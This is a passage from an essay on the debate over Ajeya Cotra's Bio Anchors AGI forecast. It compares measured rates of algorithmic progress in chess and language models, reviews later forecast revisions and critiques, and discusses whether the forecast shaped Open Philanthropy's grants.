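Xu replied by treating algorithmic progress as an exchange rate. On his view, AGI needs some number of FLOPs with 2020 methods, and one FLOP in a later year is worth N 2020 FLOPs, with N growing smoothly. Kosoy asked what this could mean if 2020 methods would never produce AGI without an astronomical amount of compute. Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and Kosoy replied that she hadn't asked how much. Xu conceded that an estimate in 2020 FLOPs might fail in the same way as an estimate of the power AGI needs in "1950 watts".

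Kokotajlo's answer was still relevant. The exchange rate makes sense if some finite amount of compute would produce AGI with 2020 methods, and Bio Anchors gives that a 90% probability. If no finite amount would, measuring the rate can't make the forecast meaningful.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess is one of the few fields where anyone can retest past progress, because the old programs still work. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke found that Stockfish, one of the strongest modern chess programs, plays as well on a 1994 home computer as the supercomputer Deep Blue did in 1997. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano then asked for the opposite test, of old software on new machines. He wanted to separate improvements that would have helped on the old hardware from those that only helped programmers use new hardware.

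Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate how much better software and modern hardware would have helped a team win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which the program Fritz won. With a version of Stockfish from about twenty years later, a team could have won using about 50 times less compute (1.7 orders of magnitude). With Fritz on modern hardware, a team could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing (more than 3 orders of magnitude). Christiano concluded that software had been several times less important than hardware, although investment in software had grown much faster.

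He then asked the same question about the playing strength of 2015, and software came out far ahead. Programs of the 1990s gain so little from extra compute at that level that reaching it would take an impractical amount. The amount is still finite, because a program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfect chess.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could tell that Rebel was worse but not by how much. From their published ratings, he expected about one draw in every 2,199 games.

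Hippke got a measurement by comparing versions of Stockfish only eight years apart. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, desktop processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times faster. That makes five doublings from software and three from hardware. Hippke attributed 50% to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, depending on which ratings he used. He tested only very fast games but expected slower ones to give the same result.

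The two comparisons disagree about whether hardware or software mattered more, and both are sound. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, wrote down a rough formula that shows how this can happen. Suppose a program's strength is the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute, plus a steady contribution from software equal to the time t. If compute grows exponentially, so that its logarithm is also t, then strength is log t + t, and it rises at a rate of

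1/t + 1.

The 1/t comes from compute and the 1 from software. Compute contributes more until t = 1 and software contributes more after that, though neither trend changes. Steiner fitted this by eye to a single game and expected other problems to behave differently.

People who forecast AGI are like a programmer in 1995 asking how strong programs would be in 2015, since their target lies beyond anything existing methods have achieved. They therefore can't infer how much compute AGI needs from hardware's large share of past progress, which Shulman stressed. Steiner made this point as well. He accepted that programmers adapt their software to the hardware they have, but thought that software could still change the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

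### Measurements on language models

Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress in language models directly. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. Later estimates, which Ho collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, are mostly similar or higher. Including margins of error, they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This includes the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

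He also explains why such numbers are unreliable. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and the tests that measure performance become too easy within a few years. His 2024 estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made the measured growth up to nine times too fast. Some estimates also agree partly by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures implying halving times of six to eight months describe three different things, one of which is the cost of running models rather than training them.

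Ho found the high estimates hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), funded by Open Philanthropy, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models and undid well-known improvements one at a time. Most of these saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and updates a running memory. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as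 better training data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one, and the trend implied about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for 2023, the implied total gain since 2012 was 3,360 times. The switch to Transformers and a later correction to how developers divide compute between network size and data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller improvements since 2017 hardly affected how performance grows with scale.

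On these figures, the advantage over an LSTM roughly doubles for every tenfold increase in compute. The compute behind notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. Someone who trained the same kind of Transformer with compute growing at that rate would therefore measure algorithmic progress of about 63% a year against an LSTM, which halves the compute needed about every seventeen months, without changing the algorithm. Against an ordinary Transformer, they would measure no progress after an initial twofold gain.

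Ho thought this result gave weight to the idea that gains depend on scale. But he was responding to an earlier version of the study, and he noted that no LSTM in it had used as much as 10^17 FLOP, while its conclusions extended to 10^23. That version estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times, six times the revised figure, so the answer depends heavily on the extrapolation. LSTMs may also look worse than they are, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier paper that Ho co-wrote, has too few models at widely different scales to test whether progress depends on scale.

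Ho thought better data was the other large part of the explanation, partly because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing the published training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, again less than the product. Patel and Han, who had trained the networks, doubted that this captured the value of the recipes. They thought that, as in Xu's model, the recipes had mostly made larger amounts of compute usable.

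### Which rate belongs in the forecast

The table compares these measurements with what Cotra's halving every two to three years would have given over the same period.

| Source | What it compares | Years | Fall in compute needed | Halving time | Fall at Cotra's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Chess programs at 1995 strength | About 20 | 50 times | 3.5 years | 100 to 1,000 times |
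| Hippke | Stockfish of 2013 and 2021 | 8 | 32 times | 19 months | 6 to 16 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at 2012's level | 7 | 44 times | 16 months | 5 to 11 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 10^16 FLOP | 11 | 20 times | 2.5 years | 13 to 45 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 10^22 FLOP | 11 | 3,360 times | 11 months | 13 to 45 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, all scales | 11 | 22,000 times | 8 to 9 months | 13 to 45 times |
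| Patel and Han | Language models at 10^19 FLOP | 6 | 15 times | 18 months | 4 to 8 times |

Cotra's rate is about right for small language models and far too slow for large ones. She cared about training runs much larger than any in the table, so the large-scale rows seem to be the relevant ones, and they would bring her date forward. But most of the gain in those rows is measured against LSTMs, and she stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer. Applying those rows to her forecast would therefore count the switch to Transformers twice. Patel and Han start from GPT-2's recipe, which is the closest to her starting point. Their rate is somewhat faster than hers, but they measured it at a scale too small for large-scale gains to show up, and they left out later stages of training, which they say account for much of the recent progress.

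Some of the measured savings also come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's output. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to repeat an achievement but doesn't help developers surpass their largest model. The first AGI can't be distilled from a larger one, so a forecaster should leave these savings out of the rate of algorithmic progress.

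The language results somewhat favor Yudkowsky. In the GPT-2 test, the older networks would have needed roughly 77 times as much compute at 2017 scale, and probably more at GPT-2's scale, whereas Cotra's rate implies a factor of two. Most of that gain came from one change of method, which is how Yudkowsky said progress happens, and Gundlach and colleagues likewise call progress more punctuated than a smooth trend. But the factor, though large, is finite, and the new method proved useful because people kept adding compute. If that pattern is general, a shortage of compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms, since some look no better than the old ones until somebody tries them at scale. This is close to what Shulman meant by software gains that follow from hardware.

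In 2021 Yudkowsky gave mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them on each input, as an example of a modest advance that might upset Cotra's calculation. He didn't expect it to go anywhere, but said that even a change of that size would undo her forecast if it cut the compute needed by more than half within two years. Developers have since adopted it, including in DeepSeek-V3. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed by about half.

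## How the 2020 forecast and the 2021 critique have fared

AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet check Cotra's date of about 2050. But hardly anyone, including Cotra, still defends that date. When Alexander looked back at her forecast in February 2026, most of the dates still under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. People now argue about why her date was too late and whether Yudkowsky had identified the reason.

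### Cotra's revisions

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 estimate for 2036 had been about 15%. She calculated that the increase amounted to seeing evidence three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Cotra shortened her forecast mainly because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote employee can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that automated most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would help build the more capable model. If people needed ten more years to develop an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut the wait to one year.

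The lower bar also weakened her case for long training examples, which had rested on the AI needing to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. An AI that writes machine-learning code can do without this ability because its work resembles its training data. She therefore gave weight to the new possibility that training would take about as much computation as training a language model roughly the size of a brain. A language model's training examples last about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 in her short-horizon anchor.

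She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting only that error moves the medium-horizon anchor's date from 2044 to about 2040.

Readers pointed to a 2022 finding that could move the forecast date in either direction. Cotra had assumed that the number of training examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in proportion, with roughly twenty or thirty examples for each parameter. By that ratio, her brain-sized network should get about ten times as many examples as she had allowed. One reader doubted that enough text existed. Another thought a network much smaller than a brain might be able to match a person, because AI developers can collect more data than a person takes in during childhood.

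Cotra did not raise her estimate of how fast algorithms had been improving, although a reader asked about it. But she expected progress to speed up as companies spent more on research and AI began to do some of it.

She acknowledged that she had a motive to change her forecast slowly, because a larger change would make her 2020 reasoning look worse. But she also said that most of her friends expected AI soon, and that in two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

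Ajeya Cotra's dates have kept moving. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any remote task "in the early 2030s", a much higher bar than the one she had set in 2022. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that there was a 10% chance AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. She also forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was about five hours, and her median forecast for December was 24 hours.

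Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a range of about 5 to 66. Despite that uncertainty, she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out automating AI research in 2026, though she still thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

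In November METR, where Cotra now works, published its estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She called the extrapolation naive, so it isn't her median forecast, but her 2020 model gave anything of the kind less than a 10% chance by 2027.

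### Correcting the growth rate

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with measurements from Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison to explain the error in Cotra's forecast too. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. They came close on spending and the price of computation, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year instead of 200%.

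Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, so this puts the requirement at 10^35, close to Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g).

| Growth a year | Whose figure | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's assumption, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
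| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Epoch AI's measurements, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander's figure of 3.6 for expected total growth may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for measured growth in physical computation alone. Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 2.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2040, much closer to Crox's 2.5. Either way, a faster rate takes one or two decades off the forecast.

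By Alexander's figures, better algorithms account for most of the difference. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress cuts the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only physical computation cuts it to 18.

The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate for more than a decade. Crox thought physical computation could keep up its pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and a similar amount on those for customers. He therefore assumed that growth in computation would slow from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s. The formula also ignores AI's own contribution to research, which would make the date earlier.

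### More than one wrong number

With a threefold gain each year, algorithms would have reached Cotra's 1,000-fold cap for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026, but the training run would still have become affordable only in 2044. So Alexander was not quite right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her model's forecast very close to today's.

The table applies a threefold yearly gain with no cap. It keeps Cotra's other assumptions, simplified as in the calculation that gave 2044.

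| Anchor | With Cotra's rate and cap | Threefold a year, no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2041 |

Even the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons becomes affordable by 2041, so the choice of anchor matters much less. But the last row requires algorithms to become ten billion times more efficient in 21 years, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Cotra's cap could still be right even though her rate was wrong. The threefold rate also somewhat favors the correction, because it counts the switch to Transformers twice.

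Crox's date of 2030 depended on a further change that Alexander doesn't mention. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the effective compute required for full automation from Davidson's 10^36 FLOP, measured by the methods of 2022, to 2 × 10^32, nearly four orders of magnitude less. He guessed that the best AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then worked out the requirement from the size of existing models and Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. The lower requirement alone gave 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after considering scenarios that ran from 2026 to 2035.

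Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence. He pointed to METR's tests from late 2024, in which AI did about as well as human researchers given four hours for the same task. But the figure was a guess about AI and didn't depend on any biological quantity. About half the correction to the successor model therefore came from dropping its old compute requirement, which Yudkowsky had always said nobody could work out from the brain.

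### Two warnings from 2022

Two critics had noticed the weak inputs four years earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since enough cheap computation eventually makes any method affordable. Alexander never found this convincing, and AGI now seems likely to arrive before it matters much whether Moore's law holds. But nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had said so herself, which he didn't mind, but he complained "that she spent time on the wrong things".

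Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Ajeya Cotra expected in her 2020 forecast. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in the price of computation as single fixed numbers.

Suppose a forecaster has twelve orders of magnitude to cover and expects to cover half an order a year, so AGI is 24 years away. If she instead considers a quarter, a half and one order a year equally likely, the wait is 48, 24 or 12 years. Her median is still 24 years, but she now gives a one-in-three chance to AGI arriving in 12. Cotra let readers change these numbers in a spreadsheet, but her published distribution didn't include the possibility that she had the rate wrong. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

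### What became of Yudkowsky's predictions

Yudkowsky refused to give a date in 2021, but he did make several testable claims. He suspected that the abilities of scaled-up GPT models would level off at about what a GPT-4 could do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and later models went far beyond it. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By February 2026, the best models could finish about half of the software tasks that take a person twelve hours.

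Yudkowsky could answer that nobody has run the experiment he described, because nobody has trained the plain GPT design with 2026's computation and without later additions. Today's leading models are still Transformers that first learn to predict text, but developers then train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems correctly. Developers also let them reason at length before answering and give them tools such as web search, and many of the models use mixture of experts. Any one of these additions could have taken the models past a limit of the plain design.

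The nearest thing to such an experiment is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Estimates that trace back to Epoch AI put training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and relied more on reinforcement learning. This suggests that OpenAI didn't think size was the best use of its money, which gives some support to the suspicion that enlarging the old design was becoming poor value. It is far from showing that scaling had reached a limit.

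Karnofsky had made a looser claim, that something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender. Five years later, his claim looks much better than Yudkowsky's. The systems that have led forecasters to expect AGI sooner descend directly from GPT-3, and the changes since then are the kind of improvement Karnofsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky was also wrong to expect little from mixture of experts. But halving the computation needed equals only about two years of the algorithmic progress Cotra had already assumed, so upsetting her forecast would have taken several such inventions close together. Something like that seems to have happened, since measured algorithmic progress was much faster than she assumed.

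Yudkowsky's better prediction was that the compute requirement would fall faster than Cotra assumed. Most measured rates since then have been well above hers. He gave no estimate of his own, but he identified which of her inputs was wrong and in which direction.

Yudkowsky has said a little about dates elsewhere. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he guessed on Twitter that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly" long from there. He added that parents conceiving a child that month might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten, which one reader took to mean a median of about late 2028. He also gave AI a 16% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, when Christiano gave it 8%. AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky's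 forecast by a factor of two, but that is weak evidence from a single question.

Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 whether or not deep learning paid off quickly, because if it didn't, so many people would be looking for something better that somebody would find it by then. Yudkowsky expected deep learning not to pay off quickly, but it did. He was right to call Cotra's date too late, but as he had told Moravec, a good date doesn't vindicate the reasoning behind it. What happened supports his claim that the compute requirement would fall, but doesn't yet support his claim that the winning method would be something other than deep learning.

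### Are reasoning models a new approach?

That last judgement depends on how new one considers reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can therefore get better results by using more computation for each answer, known as test-time compute, as well as more in training. Cotra's model did not account for this, because it counted only the computation used in training.

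Alexander sees one clear change in the trends since Cotra's forecast, which is that the length of tasks AI can do began growing faster around 2024. He doesn't think this counts as the sort of insight Yudkowsky had predicted. He argues that performance still rises predictably with effective compute, and that the gain from reasoning is probably too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

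A critic on LessWrong replied that this was what Yudkowsky had been talking about. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 had used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI had improved faster than before. The critic admitted that reasoning didn't feel like as big a break as the Transformer, but said it had changed how performance grows with computation, the one relationship Cotra relied on.

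Another commenter defended Cotra. He thought reasoning had given the field about two years of progress nearly free, but that this could not be repeated many times, because a model that thinks for long enough costs more than a person. He also thought reinforcement learning was between a thousand and a million times less efficient than learning to predict text, and that it had produced quick gains because developers had used so little of it before. He concluded that Cotra was wrong, but that her error did not discredit her method.

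If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an invention worth two years of progress adds about two orders of magnitude. At the 2.6-fold a year that Cotra's inputs imply, the same gain takes five years. One such invention would therefore have moved her date noticeably, but not from 2050 to 2030.

A forecaster can always count an invention like this as algorithmic progress afterwards, by asking how much extra training would have given the same result. The framework can therefore fit any outcome, so its fit with what happened is weak evidence for it. It would have been stronger evidence if somebody had used the framework in 2022 to predict that task lengths would start growing faster in 2024.

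### Good anchors or good luck

Alexander also thinks the anchors did well, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and left the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, near the middle. He says removing the others would barely change the estimate. In the simplified arithmetic, removing them moves the median from 2052 to 2044.

His evidence about the horizons is weaker than it looks. He considers the anchor based on seconds ruled out because METR's tests show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon was the length of the examples developers would have to train it on. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about one second, now complete tasks many thousands of times longer. If anything, this favours the short-horizon anchor,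 as Cotra had begun to suspect in 2022.

The LessWrong critic was more troubled by what went into the average. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. Cotra included their computation, though he thought it obvious that what individual worms compute has no bearing on how people evolved. He compared her to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth with a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work, and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with better technology. The two effects may cancel out, but a prime minister who read the forecast would start to doubt the 2.5%.

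He also explained why rough estimates usually work. If you multiply five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This holds only when the guesser knows roughly what each quantity is. If one guess is unrelated to the answer, the others can't correct for it. The analogy is a little unfair to the evolution anchor, since Karnofsky defended it as a generous upper bound, which doesn't have to be close to the true value. But Cotra also included the anchor in an average, and an estimate used that way does have to be close.

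In 2015, another commenter's employer asked him to estimate how much carbon fibre carmakers would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he refused to give a number and instead wrote a report on the ways the market might develop and what to do in each case. He thought Bio Anchors would have been useful as a private exercise, but that publishing its estimate with so many caveats was a mistake.

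A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled Cotra's answer before she began, and that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not dishonesty, and noted that her later changes moved in the same direction as opinion around her. A reply that appears to be Alexander's said that looking into the matter had made him believe this less, because Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress that existed and so had little room to choose.

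The commenter answered that she had plenty of room to adjust the forecast, since her 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. This is a good point about the model but not much evidence about her motives, as the commenter partly conceded by calling the theory "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Her own account doesn't settle the question either, since she described pressures in both directions.

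Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anybody should trust a method that could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and why Kokotajlo didn't admit that his intuition had come first. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuition. He accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe, but said he used the model to express and refine his judgement.

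Both of them can be right. The spreadsheet didn't determine the date, but Kokotajlo used it to see which of his disagreements with Cotra mattered, and he resolved them better than she did. A method that depends on its user's judgement is still useful to someone with good judgement, but much less useful to a foundation that wants a number it can rely on without knowing whose judgement to trust.

### Whether the forecast steered money

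This is why Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025. According to him, Open Philanthropy's median forecast for AGI was more than thirty years away, and it put the chance that AI would destroy humanity below 10%. He believed that it had reached these views by invalid reasoning, let them control its grants, and promoted them over saner ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that, to get money, his own institute would have to satisfy the thinking in Cotra's report and in one by Carlsmith on the risk of catastrophe.

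He asked people who had been there to contradict him with evidence that somebody who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial grants or the foundation's publicity before ChatGPT. Showing that the foundation had tolerated dissenters or invited them to give talks would not be enough.

One respondent said that such views had strongly affected decisions. Many staff thought AI would come within thirty years, or put the danger above 10%. Many also thought their money could do more good if AI came early, so they gave that case special attention. The respondent had the impression that most of the foundation's spending on AI safety had gone to work aimed at early and dangerous AI. Yudkowsky replied that a funder who thinks disaster is distant and unlikely, and pays for papers just in case, tends to get papers that do net harm. The respondent thought this described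 the staff's thinking poorly.

Others pointed to the foundation's publication of Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, which might suggest that the foundation had waited until early dates were respectable. But somebody who had worked on the engineering said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT.

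Cotra's 2020 forecast of training costs was a much better guide to the industry's growth than one made two years later by a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their record on other questions. Cotra forecast a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. The superforecasters expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two or three, while the superforecasters' was too low by more than a factor of ten within three years.

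Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had sensed which answers the foundation wanted. He cited its contest for essays challenging its views on AI, where he said all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. His opponent answered that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have given figures closer to its own, but theirs were much lower. A simpler explanation, the opponent said, was that nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

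All of this is from memory, and nobody produced a list of grants sorted by the views behind them. But before the argument began, Cotra wrote in her 2022 update that earlier dates should in theory have led the foundation to move money from other causes to AI, but that in practice they made no difference, because it already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and assess good grants for. If so, a median of 2050 didn't reduce total spending on AI. It could still have influenced which groups got the money, and that was Yudkowsky's complaint.
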